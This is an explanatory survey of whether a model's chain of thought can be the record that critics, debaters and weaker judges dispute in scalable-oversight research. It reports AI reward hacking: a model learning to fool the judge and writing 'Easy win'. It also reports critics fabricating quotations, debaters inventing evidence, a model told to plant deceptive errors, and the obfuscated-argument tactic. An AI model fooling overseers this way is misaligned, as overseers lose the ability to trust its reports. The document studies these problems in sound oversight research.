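# Can critics and debaters use a model's chain of thought as the record they dispute?

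## What can be disputed about a model's written reasoning?

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A user can ask for these steps with an instruction such as "think step by step", and developers also train models to produce them unasked. Writing them out tends to help on problems that take several steps, and a person can read them afterward.

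A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it commits to an answer, and a raw trace is one that nobody has edited. A trace usually divides into steps, meaning numbered items or paragraphs, but where one step ends and the next begins depends partly on layout. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) starts a new step wherever the model leaves a blank line. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that the size of steps split this way depends on how the model's training examples looked.

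People may be able to read a model's reasoning steps without being able to judge them. Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) gives the example of asking a model to propose molecules that might treat a new disease. A proposal is not much use if nobody can tell whether it is good. The same difficulty arises in training, where developers may use an older model to grade a newer one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger that the newer model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Scalable oversight is the field's name for the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

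### Critics, debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to judge answers that people can't evaluate alone. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. Harder tasks have answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, but its objections might also be flawed, and so might the replies. Continuing this exchange of objections and replies leads to a debate.

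In the simplest version, two AI agents each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything about Alaska and Bali, because each agent has a reason to raise whatever would defeat the other's case. Skilled opponents can keep narrowing the argument until the judge has only one small claim to check.

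Debate depends on the unproven assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for each setting. Bowman also worries that human judges may have blind spots that practice cannot remove.

The roles have since acquired fairly settled names:

- A judge is the person or model whose verdict decides the dispute. The judge is usually weaker than the models it hears.
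- A debater is a model rewarded for convincing the judge of its side against an opponent.
- A critic is a model that examines another model's work and states what is wrong with it.

A critic can agree with the answer it examines, as in the format used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). By contrast, Kenton and colleagues give their critic whatever share of the reward the answering model fails to win, which makes it a debater as well. To find out whether opposition helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

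First-error localisation means naming the earliest faulty step, which is harder than saying that an error exists. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. It typically returns numbers rather than the reasons a critic would give, so a judge has less to examine.

### Four texts that could serve as the record

A dispute needs a record, meaning a text that the critics, debaters and judge can all see and argue over. Irving's debaters produce theirs as they debate. A model that reasons before answering has already produced a lot of text, and there are at least four candidates for the record.

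The raw trace is the closest to the source and the hardest for an outsider to get. Models with downloadable weights expose it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the raw text of those models is meant for analysis and safety research, and advises developers not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions. Models that run only on a company's servers give less access. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that requests to reproduce the reasoning in the response may be refused. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers can get a summary but not the raw text. A laboratory can therefore hold disputes over its own models' raw traces, and anyone can do so with an open model, but an independent critic of a leading commercial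 model generally cannot.

An outsider may get the provider's summary instead of the reasoning itself. Google's *Gemini thinking* calls these "thought summaries". Anthropic has a different model write them and, for its recent models, returns no summary unless the developer requests one. If a critic finds a gap in a summary, the original reasoning may have had the gap, or the summariser may have dropped a step. The summariser can also leave out an error that was in the original reasoning.

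A shown solution is the explanation a model writes for others to read, after its raw trace or apart from it. In the game Kenton and colleagues run, both players reason in private, and the judge and the opponent see only the visible response. A shown solution can leave out false starts, as a published proof does, which makes it easier to check but also gives the model a chance to choose what to present.

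The last candidate is the log of an agent, a model that works through a task using tools such as search engines or code. Cui and colleagues use the word "trajectory" for the whole sequence of model calls in one attempt at a task. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) count tool traces as externalised reasoning, on a par with written steps, because an observer can inspect them. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather in Paris; the model thinks, calls a weather tool, receives "20°C, sunny" and answers. Because the tool's reply did not come from the model, a critic can check the answer against something other than the model's own account, and can perhaps run the tool again. The log does not make the model's reasoning more accessible, though. Someone outside the company may see all the actions and observations but find the reasoning between them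 summarised or blank.

### Two different complaints

A critic can dispute any record of a model's reasoning in two different ways, by arguing that a step is wrong or by arguing that the stated reasoning is not why the model gave its answer.

A critic can first dispute a step's validity, meaning whether it is true or follows from what precedes it. Lee and Hockenmaier find that researchers working on factual questions usually ask whether the earlier steps entail a step, while those working on mathematics ask whether the calculation is correct. They classify a misreading of the question separately, as a failure of groundedness, but a critic can treat both kinds of error as wrong steps. Suppose a trace falsely states that Einstein died in 1965. If the question gave the year as 1955, the model misread it. If earlier steps established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the model drew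 the wrong conclusion from its own premises.

The second complaint concerns faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. In an invented example, a model has to find the price of six tickets at £14 each, and someone has left a note in the prompt that reads "answer: 84". The model writes that 6 × 10 = 60, that 6 × 4 = 24, and that 60 + 24 = 84. Every step is valid, but the trace is unfaithful if the model took 84 from the note and would have answered 94 had the note read 94.

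Without the note, the model writes that 6 × 10 = 60, that 6 × 4 = 26, and that the total is 86. If it did go wrong at 6 × 4 and carry the mistake forward, changing the 26 to 24 would change the answer to 84. The trace would then be faithful but invalid, because it accurately reports reasoning that contains a mistake.

Lee and Hockenmaier warn that many authors use "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is roughly validity. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) compares this sense with a stricter one in a toy problem, where a starting expression *e*₁ leads to an intermediate one *e*₂, which leads to the result *e*₃. By the consistency standard, a model is faithful if it writes the correct *e*₂ and *e*₃. The stricter standard is tested by replacing *e*₂ with an expression that does not follow from *e*₁.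 A model that reasons stepwise computes its result from the replacement, while a model that skips the step still computes it from *e*₁. Without the replacement, both models can write exactly the same text.

### What faithfulness requires

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the idea into four requirements. Causal relevance means that the individual steps affect the answer. A statement is irrelevant if the model gives the same answer when the statement is replaced with its negation. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the reasoning, not from some other source that the reasoning justifies afterwards. Completeness means that the text includes every critical cause of the answer. Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic.

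Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required for faithfulness, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, yet they also call all four of their criteria, including soundness, jointly necessary. The first statement seems better, and soundness belongs with validity instead. If faithfulness required sound reasoning, there could be no faithful account of a model's mistake such as 6 × 4 = 26.

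Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more mathematical version. Write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer passes through the written steps, from *P* to *C* to *A*, with no shortcut from *P* straight to *A*. They ask for three things:

- Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once someone has read the trace.
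- Completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. This is the extra information that the prompt gives about the answer to someone who already has the trace.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the trace, so that disturbing the trace changes the answer.

The ticket example with the note passes the first test, since anyone who reads "60 + 24" can predict the answer. It fails the second because changing the note to 94 changes the answer even if the trace stays the same. It also fails the third because changing 24 to 26 in the trace would leave the answer at 84.

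Individual steps can also be more or less necessary to the answer. A step is consequential if it measurably changes the probability that the model gives a particular answer. A false step may be inconsequential, for example if it is an error in a side calculation that the model never uses.

For a trace to be complete, Barez and colleagues want it to include the causally important factors, and they accept that it will leave out most of the internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further in the model's defence, arguing that an explanation in words compresses what happened, so a trace that omits an influence may be incomplete without being false. That distinction is fair, but it is a weaker defence when the omitted influence decided the answer, as the note did.

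*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, where a text reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, where the decision also depends on the text. Only a text written before the decision can be causally faithful. A provider's summary of the reasoning can at best describe it accurately, because the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary (Anthropic states this of its own summaries).

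The two complaints therefore need different kinds of proof. A judge can often settle "this step is wrong" with the record, the question and a little arithmetic. "This is not why you gave that answer" is a claim about the model. Sometimes the text reveals the mismatch, as when the steps arrive at 86 and the model answers 84. In general, though, the internal reasoning is unobservable. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) name this in *FAITHCOT-BENCH* as the central obstacle to labelling any single trace faithful or unfaithful. Jia and colleagues state explicitly that nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether the reasoning was necessary for the answer. To find out, someone has to alter the trace and see what the model does.

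### What the dispute is for

Which complaint deserves the judge's time depends on what the judge wants to find out.

When the aim is to check an answer, faulty steps matter as evidence about the answer, but the faithfulness of the reasoning hardly matters. Kenton and colleagues instruct their judge to rule on whether the final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The sum 60 + 24 = 84 establishes the price of the tickets even if the model copied it from a note. Similarly, the judge in Irving's original game needs to know whether the passport will arrive, not whether it was the reason Alice preferred Alaska. Ignoring faithfulness is safest when the steps amount to a proof. The steps behind a medical diagnosis rarely do, and a judge who assumes the model weighed the symptoms it lists is relying on faithfulness.

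Suppose instead that the trainer wants to reward good reasoning so that the model does more of it. A correct answer is no longer enough, because a model can reach one through invalid steps. Nwadike and colleagues argue that accuracy on final answers is little help in diagnosing how a model succeeds or fails, and they propose measuring validity and faithfulness separately. The trainer can use validity to decide which steps to reward, but whether the reward reinforces those steps depends partly on whether the model actually used them. If the model took its answer from the note, rewarding the ticket calculation may strengthen the habit of looking for notes.

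The third aim is to learn a model's motives, or more precisely, what it was responding to. For this aim, the main objection is that the trace may be unfaithful, and especially that it may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a medical model whose trace justifies a recommendation without mentioning that the model relied on a spurious correlation in its data. Every clinical statement in such a trace could be true, so a critic who looked only for wrong steps would find none.

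## Which text do existing debate and critique systems put in dispute?

In the leading debate experiments, the players argue over a shown solution or a few short speeches, and each player's raw chain of thought stays private, even from the judge. The most developed example is the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which used debate to train a model as well as to test one.

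### Alice's solution and Bob's critique

The game has two players. Alice receives a competition-style mathematics problem, thinks in private, and writes a visible solution ending in a final answer. Bob receives the problem and the visible solution, also thinks in private, and writes a critique. A single model plays both parts under different instructions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a weaker model that training never updates. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

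The judge votes eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in Alice's favour, and Bob receives 1 − *r*. The true answer has no effect on either reward, because the researchers wanted to imitate tasks that have no answer key. They use the true answer only to measure how well Alice and the judge perform.

Alice's instructions warn that the judge may be the less capable party and will depend on the written explanation. The shown solution is therefore meant to persuade as well as explain, and Alice has little reason to mention doubts in it.

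Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, Alice writes solutions for the judge and there is no Bob. In the other comparison, the answer key replaces the judge, which gives a rough ceiling on what any judge could achieve. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap:

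(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

A gain of two percentage points is small, and the 45% is imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single training run. The researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because Alice was learning to fool the judge. With Bob present, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is useful.

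In a transcript from the later part of baseline training, the judge, working without a critic, accepts a wrong answer to a counting problem. A boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile, in order, over the course of a day, and the secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, counts the possible subsets of the other seven letters, and answers 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch, and allowing for these cases gives the correct answer, 704. Alice's visible text doesn't defend the assumption, but it does include an imaginary Bob who finds no flaws, predictions that the judge will follow the argument, and the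 words "Easy win".

That text was the visible solution, although much of it reads like notes to oneself. Hiding the thinking section evidently doesn't guarantee a tidy explanation in the visible part.

In a transcript from debate training, the critic, Bob, had everything he needed to refute Alice's answer in her shown solution. Alice has to minimise an expression involving three positive numbers and reduces the task to finding the smallest possible value of a quantity *E*. Suitable numbers exist only if a certain cubic equation has three positive roots. Alice checks a weaker condition, that the derivative of the cubic has real roots, and takes the smallest *E* that satisfies it. Bob objects that the cubic has only one real root at this value, so the three numbers don't exist. The judge rules against Alice.

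### Limits on the critic, and on the verdict

Bob had to make that objection in at most 100 words. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and deducted reward when a critique ran over. In preliminary experiments without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues think that training a critic will normally have this result unless something restrains it. They also acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

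Even with the limit, Bob didn't become a neutral reviewer. Some instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. Later Bob rarely conceded under any instructions, because conceding earns nothing when the reward is 1 − *r*. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which is useful, but also to quibble over ambiguities in the problem's wording.

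The researchers tested whether solutions in numbered steps are easier to judge. They left out Bob, the critic, and asked Alice for short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format diverted effort from the mathematics. Because the test had no critic, it can't show whether numbered steps would help one.

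The judge rules only on the final answer, which Kenton and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. If Alice reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, the accuracy figures still count it as a success. Even if Bob proves that one of her steps is wrong, her answer may still be right, so the judge has to work out the correct answer independently. That is much more work than confirming a local error, and it can remove part of debate's appeal, which was that the judge would need to check only one small claim.

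### Speeches, quotations and finished work

Older debate experiments put even less of a model's reasoning on the record. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters read a science-fiction story, and each argued for a different assigned answer to a question about it. They exchanged speeches of up to 150 words over three rounds. The judge saw the question and both answers but not the story. Each debater could plan in a scratchpad that no other player saw.

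The debaters could also quote the story. A tool compared each quotation with the original text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. The record therefore consisted of the speeches plus some quotations whose wording the judge could rely on. A verified quotation could still mislead out of context, but the opponent had also read the story and could point this out.

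Judges did well with this record. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help, while model judges did so 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. The comparison may overstate debate's advantage over consultancy because, as Elasky and colleagues note, a consultant looks artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

Assigning the answers also changes what a critic can dispute. The debater argues for its answer because the researchers told it to, so readers shouldn't treat its speech as an account of why the model believes that answer. A debater could conclude in its scratchpad that its answer was wrong and still argue for it. The opponent therefore has no grounds to object that the speech is unfaithful, and can attack only whether its claims are true and support the answer. Alice, by contrast, chooses the answer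 and presents the solution as the reasoning that leads to it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of debate with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies, with three speeches per side of at most 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so short public speeches can make a judge more accurate without access to any private reasoning. Weaker AI judges mostly didn't improve.

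Critique research before 2025 mainly examined finished work. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of passages, and people who read the critiques noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. A reader can compare a summary with its source and can run code, so neither system needed a record of how the first model had produced its work.

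Sharing the disputed text with everyone doesn't stop a debater from misrepresenting it. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. The judge often believed him even though it had the solution. A rebuttal from Alice made the judge more reliable, although she also turned to bold type and accusations. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour when models debated whether a finished response contained a mistake. Debaters that competed to win made overconfident claims and fabricated evidence. In four of six pairings, the debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model did alone, on a measure that rewards catching errors. The researchers' alternative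 has the debaters cooperate and, like Khan's experiment, checks that quotations match the text exactly.

### Systems that let critics see the steps

A few systems do show critics the reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) gives several models a problem, a reasoning trace divided into marked steps, and the final solution. Each juror first works alone to list defects, describing what went wrong in each case, naming the steps involved, citing evidence, and rating the severity from neutral to fatal. Jurors are instructed to rewrite any comment that would fit a different problem equally well.

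Here jurors judge the trace itself, which shows that critics can work from a step-by-step record. But the first round has no opposing sides. Unlike Bob, jurors don't get a higher reward for finding fault, and nobody defends the trace against mistaken criticism. It would be risky to assume that the same record would work in a debate between opponents.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) studies a more cooperative kind of debate, in which models work on the same problem and read one another's responses. Each model must rederive the key steps before reading the others' responses, and should consider an objection only if it identifies a specific step with a wrong number, formula or factual claim. This rule would exclude many of Bob's quibbles. However, the models write out their reasoning because they are instructed to, so they exchange something closer to a shown solution than to a raw trace.

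### What an outsider can dispute

Outsiders usually see only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary. Anthropic says it summarises to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for summarising the reasoning of its earlier models o3 and o4-mini.

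All three large American providers send developers an encrypted representation of the full reasoning. The developer sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic and Google call it a signature. OpenAI, in a guide that covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes its reasoning items as opaque and confirms that they don't reveal the text. Developers can see how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model used for reasoning, which can be tens of thousands, but they can't read any of them.

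Summaries fill part of the gap. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary has three lines of working, starting with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, and arrives at 21. A critic can check that all three lines are correct, but can't tell whether Claude wrote them on its first attempt or after failed attempts that the summariser left out. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese page that names Gemini 3.8 Flash, warns developers that certain kinds of thinking content, such as images, may come without a summary.

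An outsider also cannot test faithfulness by altering the trace, because Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks unmodified. If the server sent a block with its text omitted, it ignores anything the developer writes into that block and restores the original from the encrypted copy.

The remaining option is to test the prompt, which anyone can edit. In the ticket example, an outsider could change the note and see whether the model's answer changed too. If it did, and the explanation never mentioned the note, that would be good evidence that the explanation was incomplete. But the outsider would first have to suspect the note, which a raw trace might have mentioned.

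An independent critic of a hosted model can therefore dispute the model's answer, the steps of any solution it shows, and the record of its tool use. The critic can also dispute the steps in a summary of the model's reasoning, but with less confidence. To dispute raw traces, the critic would need a lab's cooperation or an open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Should an opponent read the private reasoning?

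One reason to let Bob read Alice's hidden thinking as well as the solution is that the hidden text may contain the best evidence against the solution. In one version of their game, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to deceive the judge by solving the problem correctly in the hidden section, planning a subtle error that would change the answer, and then presenting the faulty solution as sincere. If Alice complied and Bob could quote the plan, Bob wouldn't need to find the error in the mathematics. But training taught Alice to disregard the instruction, probably because correct solutions were an easier way to win. Training might not have this effect on a model that could win more easily by deceiving the judge.

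A debater's private reasoning could also reveal an aim that it can pursue without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. An opponent that sees only the argument has no false statement to refute. The debater's private reasoning might explain why it chose that evidence, if it wrote its reasons down.

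The same argument applies to Bob, the critic. Under one version of the instructions, if Bob can't find a mistake, Bob should not suggest that the solution is correct, but should direct the judge to the part that most needs attention. Knowing that Bob had searched and found nothing would give the judge useful evidence in Alice's favour, but Bob keeps this private under the present rules.

A shown solution, however, at least commits Alice to one version of the argument, while a raw trace gives a hostile critic a lot to misuse. A model may write 6 × 4 = 26 and correct it two lines later. Bob, who gains from every vote against Alice, has a reason to quote the error and leave out the correction. Alice could reply, but the judge would then have to search a trace that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and judges in these experiments have believed invented quotations from much shorter texts.

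Practical concerns can also favor judging only what a system formally submits. *JustDiag!* (2026), which describes a system for finding the causes of technical faults, gives its judges a final diagnosis and a compressed justification instead of the hidden chain of thought. The paper cites better reproducibility and less dependence on brittle traces as benefits. However, a low score for reasoning may mean only that a method produced a poor written justification.

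If Bob's quotations from Alice's hidden thinking lower her reward during training, she will learn to think in ways that give him nothing to quote, and the trace may become less informative for everyone.

Theoretical work on debate supports disclosing the information that proves a claim, which theorists call a "witness". This is narrower than a trace. For the claim that 391 is not prime, the factor 17 is a witness. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes an earlier formal model in which the debater announces the witness at the start, so that the opponent and the judge both have it. The paper asks whether a debater could instead keep the witness secret from the two of them together, since they might cooperate, and proves an impossibility result in an abstract setting. The result supports disclosing the witness, but it has little bearing on the false starts and private plans in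 a trace, because a debater can reveal the factor 17 without revealing how it found that factor.

On balance, the case for opening the trace to dispute is weak when the judge only needs to know whether an answer is right and the solution shown contains a full argument for it. The case is much stronger when the judge wants to know what the model was trying to do, because a solution written to persuade is poor evidence of that.

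No published experiment appears to have tested the question directly. A test could use the existing game, with the same problems, judge and word limits, and let Bob read Alice's hidden thinking in half of the training runs. Researchers could then compare Alice's and the judge's accuracy across the two sets of runs, and check whether Alice's hidden thinking changed when Bob could read it. They would also need something like Khan's quotation tool, because a judge who had not read all of Alice's hidden thinking could not otherwise tell whether Bob was quoting it or making it up.

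## Why would a written chain of steps help a weaker judge?

A judge who can't redo a long piece of reasoning may still be able to check one line of it. Theoretical work on debate is about when checking one line is enough, and how two opponents could lead the judge to the right one.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In an invented example, a shop's ledger has 1,024 entries. Alice says the closing balance is £4,127 and Bob says it is £4,100. The judge can add one entry to a balance but doesn't have time to add up all of them. In each round, Alice and Bob state the balance at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If they agree there, their disagreement arises in the second half, and if they differ, it arises in the first.

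| Round | Balance after entry | Alice | Bob | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | £1,655 | £1,655 | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | £2,577 | £2,550 | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | £2,104 | £2,104 | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | £2,409 | £2,382 | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | £2,236 | £2,236 | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | £2,271 | £2,271 | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | £2,298 | £2,298 | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | £2,395 | £2,368 | 697–700 |
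| 9 | 698 | £2,305 | £2,305 | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | £2,310 | £2,310 | 700 |

After ten rounds, the debaters agree that the balance was £2,310 before entry 700 but disagree about the balance after it. The entry records a receipt of £58. The judge adds 58 to 2,310, gets 2,368, and rules for Bob, because Alice had added 85. A ledger with a million entries would take only 20 rounds.

Alice can't hide her error by changing her story along the way. She has committed to a wrong closing balance, so whichever midpoint she names, at least one half must contain a false step.

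Irving and colleagues describe a version in which only Alice gives midpoints and Bob says which half is wrong. They apply it to counting the primes up to a very large limit. Alice gives a total for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob picks the half with the false count, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge adds and subtracts a few totals and tests whether that number is prime. With ideal players, this kind of debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect trained models to reach that limit.

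Halving works well for a ledger because later entries depend on earlier ones only through one number, the balance. In a reasoning trace, a late paragraph can draw on anything written before it, so the "state" at the midpoint is all the text so far, and halving would save the judge little reading. Another version suits traces better, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from the steps it relies on.

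In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge then has to read. They treat the computation as a circuit of gates, each with two yes-or-no inputs and one output. For a circuit of size *s*, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. With 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits: ten for the location Bob names, one for the disputed output and two for its inputs. This is an ideal rather than an estimate for real disputes, because the result assumes all-powerful debaters, and a paragraph of a trace is much longer than a bit and may depend on many earlier lines.

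### What the narrowing depends on

A written chain of steps can help a weaker judge only if the steps stay fixed. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges, and dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements early on, then later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The proposed remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the organisers save a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. The fixed wording of a finished trace helps, but it can still be ambiguous.

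The conclusion also has to follow from the steps. Every entry in a ledger counts towards the closing balance, so one wrong addition makes the total wrong unless another error offsets it. But a model's answer may not depend on the step that a critic refutes.

Bob must be able to find the fault, and he can in the ledger because he has done all the additions himself. The theory assumes that critics will find the fault, but how often real critics do is an empirical question.

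Finally, the judge must be able to check the last step correctly. This is easy when the step is an addition, but harder when it is a claim such as "this study has a serious flaw", on which competent people may disagree.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

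They give a method in formal logic for hiding an error among many claims. To defend a false claim, *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false. Either way, exactly one assertion is false, and Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether *A* is true. Alice can then split each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

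Bob could narrow the ledger dispute because he knew at every midpoint which half contained the mistake. Here he has to guess ten times, so he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leading the judge to the false claim.

Factoring is a more familiar case. Fast tests can show that a large number has factors without revealing what they are. Alice can still argue that the number has none by claiming that there are none below some value *X* and none above it. To say which claim is false, Bob would have to make progress on factoring the number, which is hard enough that RSA encryption relies on it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that checking a proof of the fast test is far easier than factoring.

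The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, partly because the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims before they were half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

A dishonest Bob can also respond to a sound argument by saying that it contains a mistake he can't find. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees much the same thing: a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely and another who says it is likely. The judge therefore can't accept honest arguments of this kind without also accepting obfuscated ones.

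Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely only on arguments that are either small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Their evidence is a set of worked cases, which show that the tactic is available, but not how often trained models would use it.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument in enough detail that people with plenty of time could check all of it. Bob can then find a fault by carrying out the same procedure and seeing where Alice departs from it, so he never has to solve a harder problem than the one Alice claims to have solved. The factoring trick fails because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which nobody could do for a number that large.

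"Doubly efficient" means that the debaters and the judge both have a manageable amount of work. The honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power, using an amount of work that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the simplest setting, where people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

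The paper illustrates less predictable human judgement with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks human raters about that study alone. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore applies only if the final result is not too sensitive to these errors. In that case, the honest side has at least a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that chance.

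However, the protocol covers only questions whose full argument people could, in principle, read and check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident from experience but can't write such an argument for a layperson. The same may be true of a model that has learned patterns from data. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate their ability. A reasoning trace could serve as the full argument, but only if it includes everything a careful reader would need.

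### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to do without the full written argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. She earns a reward in each round if she names the right direction, and the reward grows with the size of Bob's error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

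Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

This also lets a dishonest Bob attack an honest argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. A low *ρ* means that small doubts about the subclaims create little doubt about the conclusion.

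The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If there are 12 studies and eight are favourable, overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. If those two are chosen at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being overturned, while the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* = 4.

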